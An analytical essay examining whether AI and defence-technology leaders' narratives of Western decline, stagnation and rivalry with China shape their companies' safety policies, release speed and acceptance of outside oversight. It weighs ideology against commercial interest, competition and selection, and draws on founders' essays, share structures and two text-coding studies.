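# Do AI founders' beliefs about civilisational decline shape their companies' safety choices?

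## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

In early 2026, Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, both cited foreign rivals as the reason nobody could slow AI down or regulate it heavily. Yet when the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI products without restrictions from their makers, Amodei refused and Karp sided with the Pentagon. Karp explained his view to Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, and Amodei gave his at Davos, in a session whose transcript the World Economic Forum published.

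The two men belong to a small group of executives whose companies build the most capable AI systems or sell them to armed forces. Several of that group hold strong public views about the fate of the West. Some say its progress has stalled, some that its elites have stopped believing their societies deserve defending, and many that China will gain lasting power if the United States hesitates. A natural worry is that people with these views will take risks with AI that others would not. It is hard to test whether they do, because leaders who think the country is running out of time often also run companies that earn more by moving fast.

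The companies that matter most are few:

- Palantir sells data and AI software to governments and businesses. Karp is chief executive, and Peter Thiel, another founder, is chairman.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei founded it with six others after working at OpenAI.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is chief executive.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and runs it.
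- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, which makes the Grok models.

### Ideology and the narratives of decline

"Ideology" is often used as an insult, but political scientists increasingly use the word neutrally. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and armed conflict* uses it to mean the distinctive political worldview of a person, group or organisation, which is a connected set of beliefs about how the world works and what matters in it. By that definition, everyone in the AI industry has an ideology, including people who are cautious about AI. This doesn't guarantee that ideology matters, because a worldview may make no difference to what someone does. In reply to the objection that so broad a definition does guarantee it, Leader Maynard points out that everyone has a personality too, yet theories based on personality have gained little traction in political science.

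He also rejects the habit of treating ideology and interest as opposites. Lenin and Mao thought hard about strategy, and their strategic thinking was part of their worldview. For an AI company, the question is whether one needs to know what the chief executive believes to explain how that person understands the company's interests, or whether the interests alone would explain the conduct.

A decline narrative is a leader's account of how a nation or civilisation is weakening, why, and what would reverse it. In the stagnation narrative, the danger is that technical and economic progress has slowed or stopped. In the lost-will narrative, the danger is that elites or citizens no longer believe in defending their society. The rivalry narrative, in which an authoritarian competitor will gain lasting power if one's own side slows down, often appears alongside these two. It is a separate claim because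 someone can believe it without thinking the West is in decline.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the problem is stagnation, the remedy is to build more and faster, and regulation looks like a symptom of stagnation even in a world without China. If the problem is lost will, the remedy is for engineers and companies to commit themselves to national defence, which has many implications for military contracts but few for how long to test a chatbot. The rivalry narrative supports haste only if there is a rival. Karp told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build the same tools, and Amodei's case against slowing down is conditional in the same way.

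The rivalry narrative is also the one that industry leaders share most widely. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), most leaders of the influential AI companies advocate racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Altman and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. A belief that nearly all the leaders hold cannot explain why they behave differently. If beliefs explain the differences, the relevant ones are probably the stagnation and lost-will narratives, or each leader's view of what the rivalry requires.

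### What there is to observe

Risk tolerance is the probability of serious harm that a decision-maker will accept in exchange for a benefit. Nobody can observe it directly. The closest public evidence is a company's frontier safety policy, its published rules on what testing and safeguards its strongest models need before further training or release. The thresholds in such a policy are evidence, and so are the exceptions. If a company rewrites a threshold shortly before a model would cross it, the change reveals more about its risk tolerance than the original threshold did. But conduct alone can mislead. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. One chief executive puts the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand, while the other puts it at one in fifty and thinks the gamble worthwhile. Only the second has a high risk tolerance, but an outsider can't tell that from the releases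 without knowing what each leader thought the odds were.

Deployment speed is easier to measure. An observer can count the days between the end of training and release, and how many of those days testers had with the model, and can check whether the safety documentation came out with the model or weeks later. These figures need a baseline, since better automated testing can shorten the interval without making the process less careful.

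Oversight means checks on a company by people it does not control, such as regulators, courts, outside evaluators and legislatures. A company shows its attitude to oversight in the laws it lobbies for or against, the access it gives outside evaluators and the limits it writes into contracts. A smaller sign is how its board responds to shareholder proposals. At Palantir's 2026 annual meeting, shareholders proposed an independent report on due diligence over defence-related uses, a human rights impact assessment and fuller disclosure of political spending (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). The board recommended voting against all three, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). This is weak evidence about ideology, because boards routinely oppose such proposals at companies whose leaders have no theory of civilisation.

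Contract limits are the most ambiguous sign. A vendor that forbids the Pentagon certain uses restrains the state by private decision, while one that accepts any lawful use leaves restraint to oversight by legislatures and courts. Either can present its position as the accountable one, so contract terms should not be combined with lobbying and outside access on a single scale. Karp's attitude does not fit on a single scale either, because he wants the military to have wide licence abroad and the industry to limit itself at home.

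### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the belief predicts the choice. Someone who knew only which narrative a leader held could forecast how much risk the company would run, how fast it would release and how it would treat outsiders, and could do so better than chance and better than a forecast based on the company's accounts. Two leaders with the same narrative should therefore make similar choices. Karp and Amodei count against this, because they share the rivalry narrative but are on opposite sides over military contracts. One such pair does not refute a tendency, and the two may differ in their views of decline, but then the decline narrative, rather than the rivalry narrative, would have to predict their choices.

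The weak claim is that the belief affects some choices under some conditions. Simons and Ingram's *Organization and ideology* shows one way to study it. The paper uses data from 1951 to 1965 on Israel's kibbutzim, socialist communities for which hiring wage labour was an ideological compromise, to examine how closely each community's practice followed its principles. In its theory, ideology shapes what an organisation does, while social pressure and economic incentives from a capitalist environment moderate the effect. A study designed this way can treat both belief and money as causes.

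In management research, upper echelons theory holds that executives' values and experience shape their choices. Hambrick's *Upper echelons theory* (2007) restates and refines it, more than twenty years after the original article. In international relations, Byman and Pollack describe and reject two common objections to explaining events by individual leaders. The first is that large forces such as the international system and domestic politics outweigh any individual's influence, and the second is that individuals vary too much to support general rules. The second objection still applies to AI companies, because they have perhaps a dozen leaders and almost any pattern among them could be an accident of who they happen to be.

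The weak claim has the opposite problem, because nearly any outcome is consistent with it. Whether or not a leader acts on the belief, a defender of the claim can explain the result afterwards by saying that the conditions were right or wrong. The claim becomes testable only when somebody names the conditions first. Reasonable candidates are that the leader has real freedom to choose, that the evidence about risk is ambiguous enough to leave room for judgement, and that the choice does not threaten the company's survival.

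### Three rival explanations

The cynical reading is that leaders profess beliefs that benefit them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that many prominent promoters of the story of a race with China stand to gain from it through investments, permissive regulation and other influence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) holds that officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric strategically to resist domestic rules. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that rules on copyrighted material would damage American prospects in the race, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), company witnesses in US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 tied light regulation to American values, and several senators then made the same connection.

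These works show that the rhetoric is useful, but it could also be sincere. A true believer would have told the senators much the same thing. Leader Maynard also argues that an ideology works as a tool only if the audience responds, either because its members believe it or because each expects the others to. So the cynical reading, that executives don't believe what they say, may still depend on belief among senators or customers. To tell whether people mean what they say, he points to private records and acts that require sacrifice. When the Soviet archives opened, historians found that officials had taken communist doctrine seriously in meetings they never expected the public to see. For companies, the equivalent evidence would be internal messages and decisions that lose money. By that standard, Palantir's support for the Pentagon is weak evidence of belief, because the company also has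 a financial reason to offer it. According to its annual report for 2025, a substantial portion of its revenue comes from government contracts.

Competition could explain companies' safety choices whatever their founders believe. If a company would lose customers and its best researchers by delaying a release for a month, cautious and reckless leaders will release at about the same time. At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination, and Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. Competition is a plausible reason why neither takes the extra time both would like.

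Whether competition is a separate explanation from ideology depends partly on who the companies are competing with. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the narrative of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese companies do build strong models, but what China is trying to achieve with them is disputed. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the pressure from other American laboratories is real, while the pressure from China is partly a belief. An analyst who counts both as competition would then attribute some of the effect of ideology to competition. The 2026 paper also warns that China may feel compelled to race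 if the narrative takes hold, which could then look like evidence that the narrative was right.

Selection is the least discussed of the rival explanations and perhaps the hardest to exclude. People who think that advanced AI should come slowly or not at all seldom found companies to build it. Employees choose employers whose purpose they share, and investors also choose companies partly by purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would value Anthropic's shares lower because its legal form obliges it to weigh a public mission against profit. Belief and conduct would then be correlated across companies even if no leader's belief had ever changed a decision. Leader Maynard describes people who adopt an organisation's ideas after joining, because they identify with their role, and others who conform without adopting them. Selection is the better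 explanation if a person's writings contained the narrative before they joined, and adoption or conformity is better if it appears only afterwards.

The explanations come apart most clearly at moments when something changes.

| Explanation | Belief and revenue conflict | A competitor releases sooner | The leader departs or has a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's belief | The company follows the belief and bears the cost | Responses differ with the leaders' narratives | Policy changes |
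| Commercial interest | The company follows the revenue, and the leader's story shifts to fit | Companies speed up where sales are at stake | Policy stays while the revenue does |
| Competition | The company does whatever keeps it in the race | All speed up, whatever their leaders think | Policy stays |
| Selection | The company follows the belief, because staff and investors share it | Responses differ by company | Policy stays, and any successor thinks alike |

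Only the last column separates a leader's belief from selection.

### Why founders with voting control are a special case

Managerial discretion is how much room a leader has to act on personal beliefs, given the limits set by owners, customers, law and competition. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, trace it to the industry, the organisation and the person, though they found that few studies had tried to validate the theory. A growing market with volatile demand gives leaders more discretion, while heavy regulation and powerful suppliers, buyers or competitors give them less. AI companies face conditions of both kinds. Their market is growing very fast, but Anthropic, for example, has a contract to buy computing power from SpaceX, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026).

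Shareholders at an ordinary listed company can vote out directors who back a chief executive whose convictions cost the company money, but they can't do this when the founders control the vote. Musk has 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, enough to decide the election of every director (Fortune, 2026). At Palantir, Karp, Thiel and their co-founder Stephen Cohen have a special class of share whose votes adjust to bring their combined total to 49.999999%. Without it, they and their affiliates would have about 22%. Palantir tells investors that the founders will "effectively control all matters submitted to the stockholders". They keep this power as long as they and certain affiliates together own 100 million shares or equivalents, compared with about 2.4 billion shares outstanding. A majority of the three decides how the block votes, so Karp needs the support of at least one of the other two.

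Anthropic divides control differently. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the plan in the company's October filing for a stock-market listing. One share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. A second share lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of the board. Amodei therefore has one voice in seven over the founders' share, and the seven together do not choose most of the directors. The founders' share also came months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so it cannot explain that decision. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Anthropic presents its governance as a way to keep safety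 commitments intact under pressure from public markets. But voting control will also protect founders who want to move faster.

Hassabis, by contrast, runs one part of Google, and Altman's company has a nonprofit foundation above it. If the weak claim is right, a leader's beliefs should affect SpaceX or Palantir more visibly than Google DeepMind. But the votes that let founders act on their beliefs also keep them in their jobs, so the most informative test, a change of leader, rarely happens. Evidence has to come instead from decisions that cost a company money, and from older cases such as the Cold War analysts of the RAND Corporation, the research institute that employed many of the civilians who shaped American nuclear strategy.

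## What AI and defence-technology leaders say about decline

Two of Palantir's founders disagree about what is wrong with the West. Peter Thiel thinks fear of technology has nearly stopped its progress, and he sees regulators as part of the problem. Alex Karp thinks Western engineers and elites no longer feel bound to defend the West, and he sees the state as a neglected partner. These beliefs could lead the two men to different views of safety rules.

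### The stagnation narrative: Thiel and Andreessen

Thiel's case starts from economics, with his long-standing worry that the West entered a long stagnation in the 1970s. The Nation (2025) lists slower growth, fewer world-changing discoveries and a general cultural malaise as the symptoms he sees. He backed Donald Trump in 2016 partly because he hoped people would at least start to discuss why progress had stalled. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Thiel compared AI to the internet in the late 1990s and did not predict that it would transform everything. He said it was worth trying because the alternative was stagnation.

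He also puts the argument in religious terms. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) called them surprisingly libertarian. A reader can follow the central argument without sharing the theology.

Thiel grants that technology could destroy civilisation. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he weighed nuclear weapons and other technological dangers against the danger of a single world government. The strongest version of his argument is that people who fear a technology want to stop it everywhere, because a ban in one country only moves the work to another. A worldwide ban needs an authority able to inspect and punish everywhere. Such an authority would have no rival to check it, and its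 opponents would have nowhere to flee, so the remedy may itself be a catastrophe from which nobody could recover. The New World quotes him describing the implicit solution to these fears as a "very non-democratic one world state". He thinks fear of extinction now gives people a reason to accept a world ruler, which two old stories about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, never made clear.

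Thiel concludes that societies should accept more technological risk than they do. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he also called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and argued that people who propose limits on technology threaten to bring about global totalitarian rule. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel sees these legionnaires as dupes, not villains. In his view, well-meaning people are creating the treaties, harmonised rules and coordinated pauses that a later tyrant would need.

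Thiel's argument is much stronger against a world government than against outside checks on AI companies. A state law that makes an AI company publish its test results creates no global authority, and neither does a contract with an outside evaluator. To extend his argument to these measures, Thiel has to claim that each modest rule makes the next one easier, until a global authority exists. But surveillance software would also be useful to a tyrant, and Thiel chairs a company that sells it. When Douthat raised this point in the interview, Thiel answered only that he did not think he was doing the Antichrist's work.

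Marc Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion without invoking the apocalypse. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 argues that a society that stops growing starts to fight over what it has, and then collapses. In his view, only technology can keep growth going, because rich countries have shrinking populations and natural resources are limited. He argues that slowing AI therefore causes deaths that AI would have prevented. "Our enemy is the Precautionary Principle", he writes. The principle is that people should show that a new technology is safe before they spread it. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes his line at the head of a chapter.

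Andreessen's case against delay depends on how dangerous AI is, because even a small chance of human extinction could outweigh the large but finite harm of a year's delay. He denies that AI poses this danger. In a June 2023 essay, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and wants nothing. He named Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk. His haste is therefore poor evidence of high risk tolerance, because he may simply see less danger.

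### The lost-will narrative: Karp

Karp (2023) published *Our Oppenheimer Moment* in the New York Times four months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in building more advanced AI. He wrote that nobody fully understands how large language models work, including the people who build them, that concerns about further development were "not unjustified", and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". He still called the proposal to halt development misguided.

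His argument for going ahead is about deterrence. He says that free societies need hard power to survive, that in this century they will build it on software, and that adversaries will not stop to debate the ethics of military AI. He then cites Thomas Schelling, the American game theorist, who held that violence coerces only if the other side anticipates it. This explains why the essay says that hesitation, "perceived or otherwise", will be punished. If deterrence depends on what an enemy expects, a country can weaken itself just by looking reluctant, even if its laboratories never slow down. Public argument about whether to build a weapon is then harmful in itself. This view goes further than wanting to stay ahead, and it leaves less room for the open deliberation that legislative oversight depends on.

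Karp attributes the West's hesitation to its decline. He blames a feeling that "we have already won", left over from the belief that liberal democracy triumphed for good when the Cold War ended. He complains that engineers who happily improve ad placement refuse to write software for the Marines, although they owe their fortunes to the United States.

Yet in the essay Karp also called for a "regulatory framework" and technical safeguards to limit how far AI programs could connect themselves to power grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. He wanted machines to stay subordinate to the people who made them. The inclusion of defence networks is surprising because in 2026 he told Mathews that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI products. The two positions can be reconciled if the limits apply to what software does by itself and the licence applies to what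 officers choose to do with it. But Karp does not specify in the essay who would write or enforce the rules.

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Zamiska describe how scientists, companies and the American state worked together in the mid-twentieth century on satellites, missiles and early computing. In their account, the state then gave up large-scale projects and left innovation to the market, and Silicon Valley turned to shopping, advertising and social media. They attribute this to a culture that rewards leaders for believing in nothing. They want the software industry to rebuild its relationship with government, and engineers to accept an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence and in deciding what the nation stands for.

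Belief in decline may not always lead to haste. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska write that many founders of the big consumer companies saw the United States as "a dying empire" and did not let its descent interfere with their own rise. If they are right, belief in decline led those founders to withdraw from public purposes. The same belief can support either building weapons for the state or ignoring the state and getting rich. A leader's response seems to depend on whether they think the decline can be reversed, and by whom.

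Karp has consistently argued for developing AI weapons quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran at once, and that the Pentagon should therefore develop autonomous weapons at full speed. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points. According to Fortune (2026), the military points are that the atomic age is ending, that AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence, and that American companies must build AI weapons despite protests. Palantir also repeated, almost word for word, a line from the 2023 essay that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". It described Germany's postwar disarmament as an overcorrection that helped bring about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Karp usually cites Europe to show where a loss of will leads. In remarks quoted by UnHerd, he said the continent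 "has given up on technology" and also warned that AI could cause social instability.

Critics of the book and the essay mostly focus on Karp and Palantir. When the essay appeared, Fortune (2023) noted that Karp and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, both had a financial stake in the speed they recommended. The New Yorker described the book as "equal parts company lore, jeremiad and homily", which the publisher includes among the book's praise. In 2025, 13 former Palantir employees published a letter criticising the company's work for the Trump administration, so some people who had once accepted Karp's case for serving the state objected to what that service had become. The argument is also incomplete, because even if engineers have a duty to help defend their country, that does not settle which weapons are worth building or how much testing they need before soldiers rely on them.

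Karp acknowledged in 2023 that Palantir has a financial stake in the debate, and wrote that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". He says Palantir never had to leave Russia because it never did business there. To protect civil liberties, Palantir set up a team of engineers, lawyers and philosophers early on to build privacy protections into its products, and it has an ethics hotline for staff. Karp told Mathews that Silicon Valley should form a consortium to agree what it will not do inside the United States. In a CNBC interview reported in Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*, he called Palantir the most important protector of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, and added that nobody believes it.

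Some of this counts in his favour, because a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to volunteer limits at home, where Palantir also has government customers. But the companies would control both the privacy team and the industry consortium, so these are self-restraint rather than oversight. And if the claim that Palantir's interests match the nation's is true, he would never face a choice between them that could test his sincerity.

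### Musk and Luckey

Elon Musk's warnings about decline focus more on people than on machines. He has said repeatedly that falling birth rates threaten civilisation more than global warming does, and in 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that misplaced empathy was leading the West towards suicide. He therefore advocates larger families, an end to what he calls the "woke mind virus", and a settlement on Mars while civilisation is still able to build one. This argument is a reason to develop rockets quickly, but it does not require companies to release chatbots early.

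Musk has long been one of the people in the industry most alarmed about AI. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months, and in 2024 endorsed a California safety bill that much of the industry opposed. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Few chief executives have come so close to stating their risk tolerance in public. The remark expresses curiosity, and perhaps resignation, but has nothing to do with decline.

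Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, after selling his virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook. In a TED talk in April 2025, he described a hypothetical Chinese attack on Taiwan in which American forces run out of munitions. His explanation combines lost will with lost industrial capacity. He says the country's best engineers went into consumer technology, established defence contractors had little reason to innovate, and the United States lost the ability to produce weapons in quantity. He concludes that the country should quickly mass-produce AI-guided weapons. He also defends autonomous weapons on moral grounds, arguing that nobody gains the high ground by using a land mine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He thinks elected governments, not executives, should decide how weapons are used.

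Luckey may resemble Karp partly because of selection. Three of Anduril's founders had worked at Palantir, and Thiel's venture firm was an early investor in Anduril.

### Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

The heads of the three leading AI laboratories talk much less about decline. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is about how much better life could become. He guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He also hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which liberal democracy has won for good. Karp thinks that believing in such a victory made the West complacent, whereas Amodei treats it as still to be won. He proposes an "entente strategy" in which democracies build powerful AI first, deny their adversaries the chips to do the same, and offer the benefits to countries that join them.

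His second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January 2026 and deals mainly with dangers, including AI systems that act against their makers, biological attacks and the seizure of power. The title compares humanity to an adolescent who is about to receive enormous power and may not be mature enough to hold it. He writes, "We should arm democracies with AI", a line that Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes and attacks. But he would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens, and he lists AI companies among the actors who might abuse their power. He wants governments to begin with laws that force developers to disclose their risks. The rivalry narrative therefore leads him to support both moving quickly to compete with foreign autocracies and placing outside checks on companies like his own.

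Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, expresses the least anxiety of these texts. It presents history as a climb from the Stone Age through agriculture and industry to AI. Altman advises building enough computing power to keep AI from becoming a scarce resource that countries fight wars over. The essay has almost nothing on oversight. Two months earlier, in the Washington Post, he had sounded much more like Amodei, presenting a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI and discussing an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

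Demis Hassabis has not published a comparable manifesto. In interviews he tends to describe AI as a scientific project that needs international cooperation, and the idea that the West is declining plays no visible part in his reasoning.

### What would make them slow down

Several of these leaders have said what would have to change before they accepted more restraint. Their conditions sound similar but are quite different.

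Karp told Mathews he would accept "very heavy" legal constraints "if we knew" that China, Russia and Iran would not build military AI, but he regards it as a fact that they will. Knowing this about three governments is a very high standard. Even a treaty with good inspections might leave a one-in-ten chance that someone was cheating, which would not satisfy him if he meant the condition literally. He names no step that would make the condition easier to meet.

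Amodei's statement at Davos in January 2026 was about the pace of AI development in general. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought an enforceable agreement with the foreign rivals he blamed for that pace would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out. This condition requires a sufficient lead and could still be met despite some cheating. One government could meet it largely by itself.

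Hassabis made a slower pace conditional on coordination, and he did not name a foreign enemy as the obstacle. On his account, American competitors could block a slowdown as easily as Chinese ones, which exposes a weakness in Amodei's account. Amodei is confident about Hassabis but not about Altman, Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, any of whom could decline to join a slowdown.

These statements are weak evidence of what the speakers would do, because no one has to act on a conditional promise until its condition is met. None of the three conditions involves stagnation, lost will or the fate of the West. If they accurately reflect the speakers' reasons, a reader could predict Karp's view of legal constraints from his view of China, Russia and Iran, without his writing on cultural decay. The reverse is true of Thiel and Andreessen, whose main arguments against slowing down concern growth and tyranny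 and do not depend on China. The two groups would respond differently to a credible arms-control agreement, but no event so far has shown this difference.

### Two attempts to study the texts systematically

Quoting leaders selectively can make them look more alike, or more different, than they are. Pérez-Urbina tried to avoid this by coding whole texts, sentence by sentence. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over AI, gathered 32 long texts they had published since 2017, and kept two from each of the seven who had written the most. The most recent text dates from 2025.

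Each text's score is the weighted frequency of statements that support the doctrine minus that of statements against it, per thousand words. Each code has a weight of one or two. In the paper's example, the sentence "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" gets two codes, one for treating technology as the driver of progress and one for promising a utopian future. Both have a weight of two, so the sentence adds four points to the score of a thousand-word essay. A second measure shows how balanced a text is, from 0, when all the statements fall on one side, to 0.5, when the two sides are equal.

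| Author | Score or position, by date of text |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 9.5 in July 2024; 55.2 in September 2024 |
| Vinod Khosla (Khosla Ventures) | −0.9 in 2017; 32.4 in 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | −6.4 in 2020; 28.8 in 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | Strongly positive and almost wholly one-sided in both 2023 texts |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Very strongly negative in 2023; optimistic but tempered in 2024 |
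| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | Negative in 2024, and lower than in 2023 |
| Hemant Taneja (General Catalyst) | Near zero in 2022, with the two sides almost equal |

The average is 13.4 and the standard deviation 22.5, with a range from about −23 to 55, so Pérez-Urbina is right that these leaders differ in their views. The most extreme texts in both directions appeared after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine over time. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then presented it as managed, justified or resolved in technology's favour. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he acknowledged no risk.

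Altman's two scores differ by more than 45 points, about twice the standard deviation of the whole collection, though the texts appeared only two months apart. His convictions can hardly have changed that much in a summer. One text was a newspaper article about democracy and authoritarian rivals, and the other was a short personal essay about abundance. Amodei's low score in 2023 has a similar explanation, since the text was his prepared remarks on Anthropic's safety policy at a government summit on AI safety. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect audience and occasion. If so, the rise in scores after ChatGPT could mean that executives came to believe more in technology, or only that politicians had begun to reward them for talking that way.

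The scoring also has a bias that matters for safety, because it counts proposing a technical remedy for a risk as support for the doctrine, at the higher weight. An executive who promised better tests for dangerous behaviour would therefore score higher, and so closer to Andreessen, who thinks such tests mostly unnecessary. Pérez-Urbina admits that his choice of weights was subjective, and he offers the scores as a guide to closer reading, not as a measure of anyone's beliefs. He also did not set out to measure decline. Nearly all the leaders with the strongest views on decline are missing, because Karp, Thiel and Luckey fall outside his definition of the elite, while Musk and Hassabis fall within it but had published nothing long enough to include.

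Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, chose depth over breadth and compared two essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. They could hardly look less alike. Altman's has about a thousand words and the tone of a prophet; Amodei's has about ten thousand and the tone of a careful scientist. Barkett found the same four moves in both:

- The author disclaims the role of prophet, or shows awareness of the risks, and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, before forecasting the defeat of most diseases.
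- The author makes AI's arrival look like the next step in history, and not the result of choices by particular companies and investors. Altman's three-word summary of decades of disputed research is "deep learning worked".
- The author concedes a risk and then absorbs it into the optimistic story.
- The author describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his own, while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors.

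Barkett infers that the pattern comes at least partly from the position the two companies occupy. They are rivals with different cultures and attitudes to risk, so they could be expected to sound different, but their underlying messages were similar. This makes it harder to explain the companies' conduct by their leaders' beliefs. If running a leading AI laboratory leads people to write a certain kind of essay, the essay may reflect the job as much as the person who wrote it.

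But two essays are weak evidence. Barkett chose a pair similar in genre and date, and any two optimistic essays about AI might share these moves. He acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. He also keeps his claim modest by limiting it to companies that combine leading technology with a safety mission and a public role in policy. By his own account, only these two companies fit that description, so the claim is nearly impossible to test.

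*Our Oppenheimer Moment* offers a rough comparison, because Karp runs a different sort of company. His essay departs from the pattern in two ways. First, he names Palantir's commercial stake outright. A company that sells to armies has less reason to hide its commercial role than one that presents its work as a benefit to all humanity. Second, he denies that history is on anyone's side. He argues that the West could lose, and he wants to correct the belief that it can't. Decline narratives probably need this premise, because a writer who thinks that progress will arrive anyway cannot use the fear of losing it to call people to action. The comparison fits Barkett's view that position shapes rhetoric, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that Karp believes something different.

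The two scholars also disagree about Amodei. Pérez-Urbina coded the same 2024 essay as an example of "Benign Techno-Optimism", in which real objections and non-technical remedies temper the enthusiasm. Barkett thinks the essay's concessions have no effect, because its forecasts are as sweeping as they would have been without them. Both readings are possible because both rely only on the text. A concession has some effect if the author's company later gives something up because of it, and close reading cannot show whether this happened.

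### Sincerity and effect

Thiel's San Francisco lectures are weaker evidence of sincerity than private remarks would be, because he seems to have expected them to reach the public. He billed them as off the record, and the public learned of them from leaked recordings. But *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) reports that in one lecture he said of the secrecy, "It's a pretty good marketing shtick if you want everybody to hear about something".

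Lichtenberg argues that the Antichrist Thiel describes looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. He does not conclude that the theology is insincere, and the dates are a reason for caution. By his account, Thiel has argued against the regulatory state for 30 years, starting several years before Palantir was founded in 2003. Thiel's interest in theology is also old. *Corrupting the Katechon*, a hostile reply by Farrow, says that an Austrian theologian introduced Thiel decades ago to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who wrote about the force that holds the Antichrist back. Palantir's revenue cannot have caused views that are older than the company. The views may instead have led Thiel to found and fund companies that would profit if he was right, in which case his beliefs and his financial interests would have been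 aligned from the beginning.

The subject has also brought Thiel trouble that a lobbyist would avoid. He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and in an essay published in Italian by Il Foglio as *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he recalled that a priest had publicly asked whether he should burn for heresy. He had expected the Church to ignore him. But religious language also helps him hold together a coalition of technologists and Christian conservatives, as Lichtenberg notes, so even the heresy charge may have been useful to him.

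Karp's case is harder, because everything he has published on the subject dates from his time as chief executive. His co-author, Nicholas Zamiska, is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and legal counsel to the chief executive's office. They write that Palantir's work is the action and that their book is the beginning of the theory. Taken at face value, this is the strong claim that beliefs shape conduct, applied to their own company. But the book appeared more than twenty years after Palantir was founded, so the theory may be a justification for what the company was already doing. Karp has also sought employees who share his views. He said in 2023 that those who disliked the military contracts should leave, because "We want people who want to be on the side of the West".

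Fast Company's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?* observes that tech leaders who write manifestos still need something from other people. Karp needs engineers and military customers, Altman needs electricity and chips, and Amodei needs legislators to believe that a company racing to build a dangerous technology can also be trusted to warn about it. Each would therefore have reason to write much the same text whether or not he believed it.

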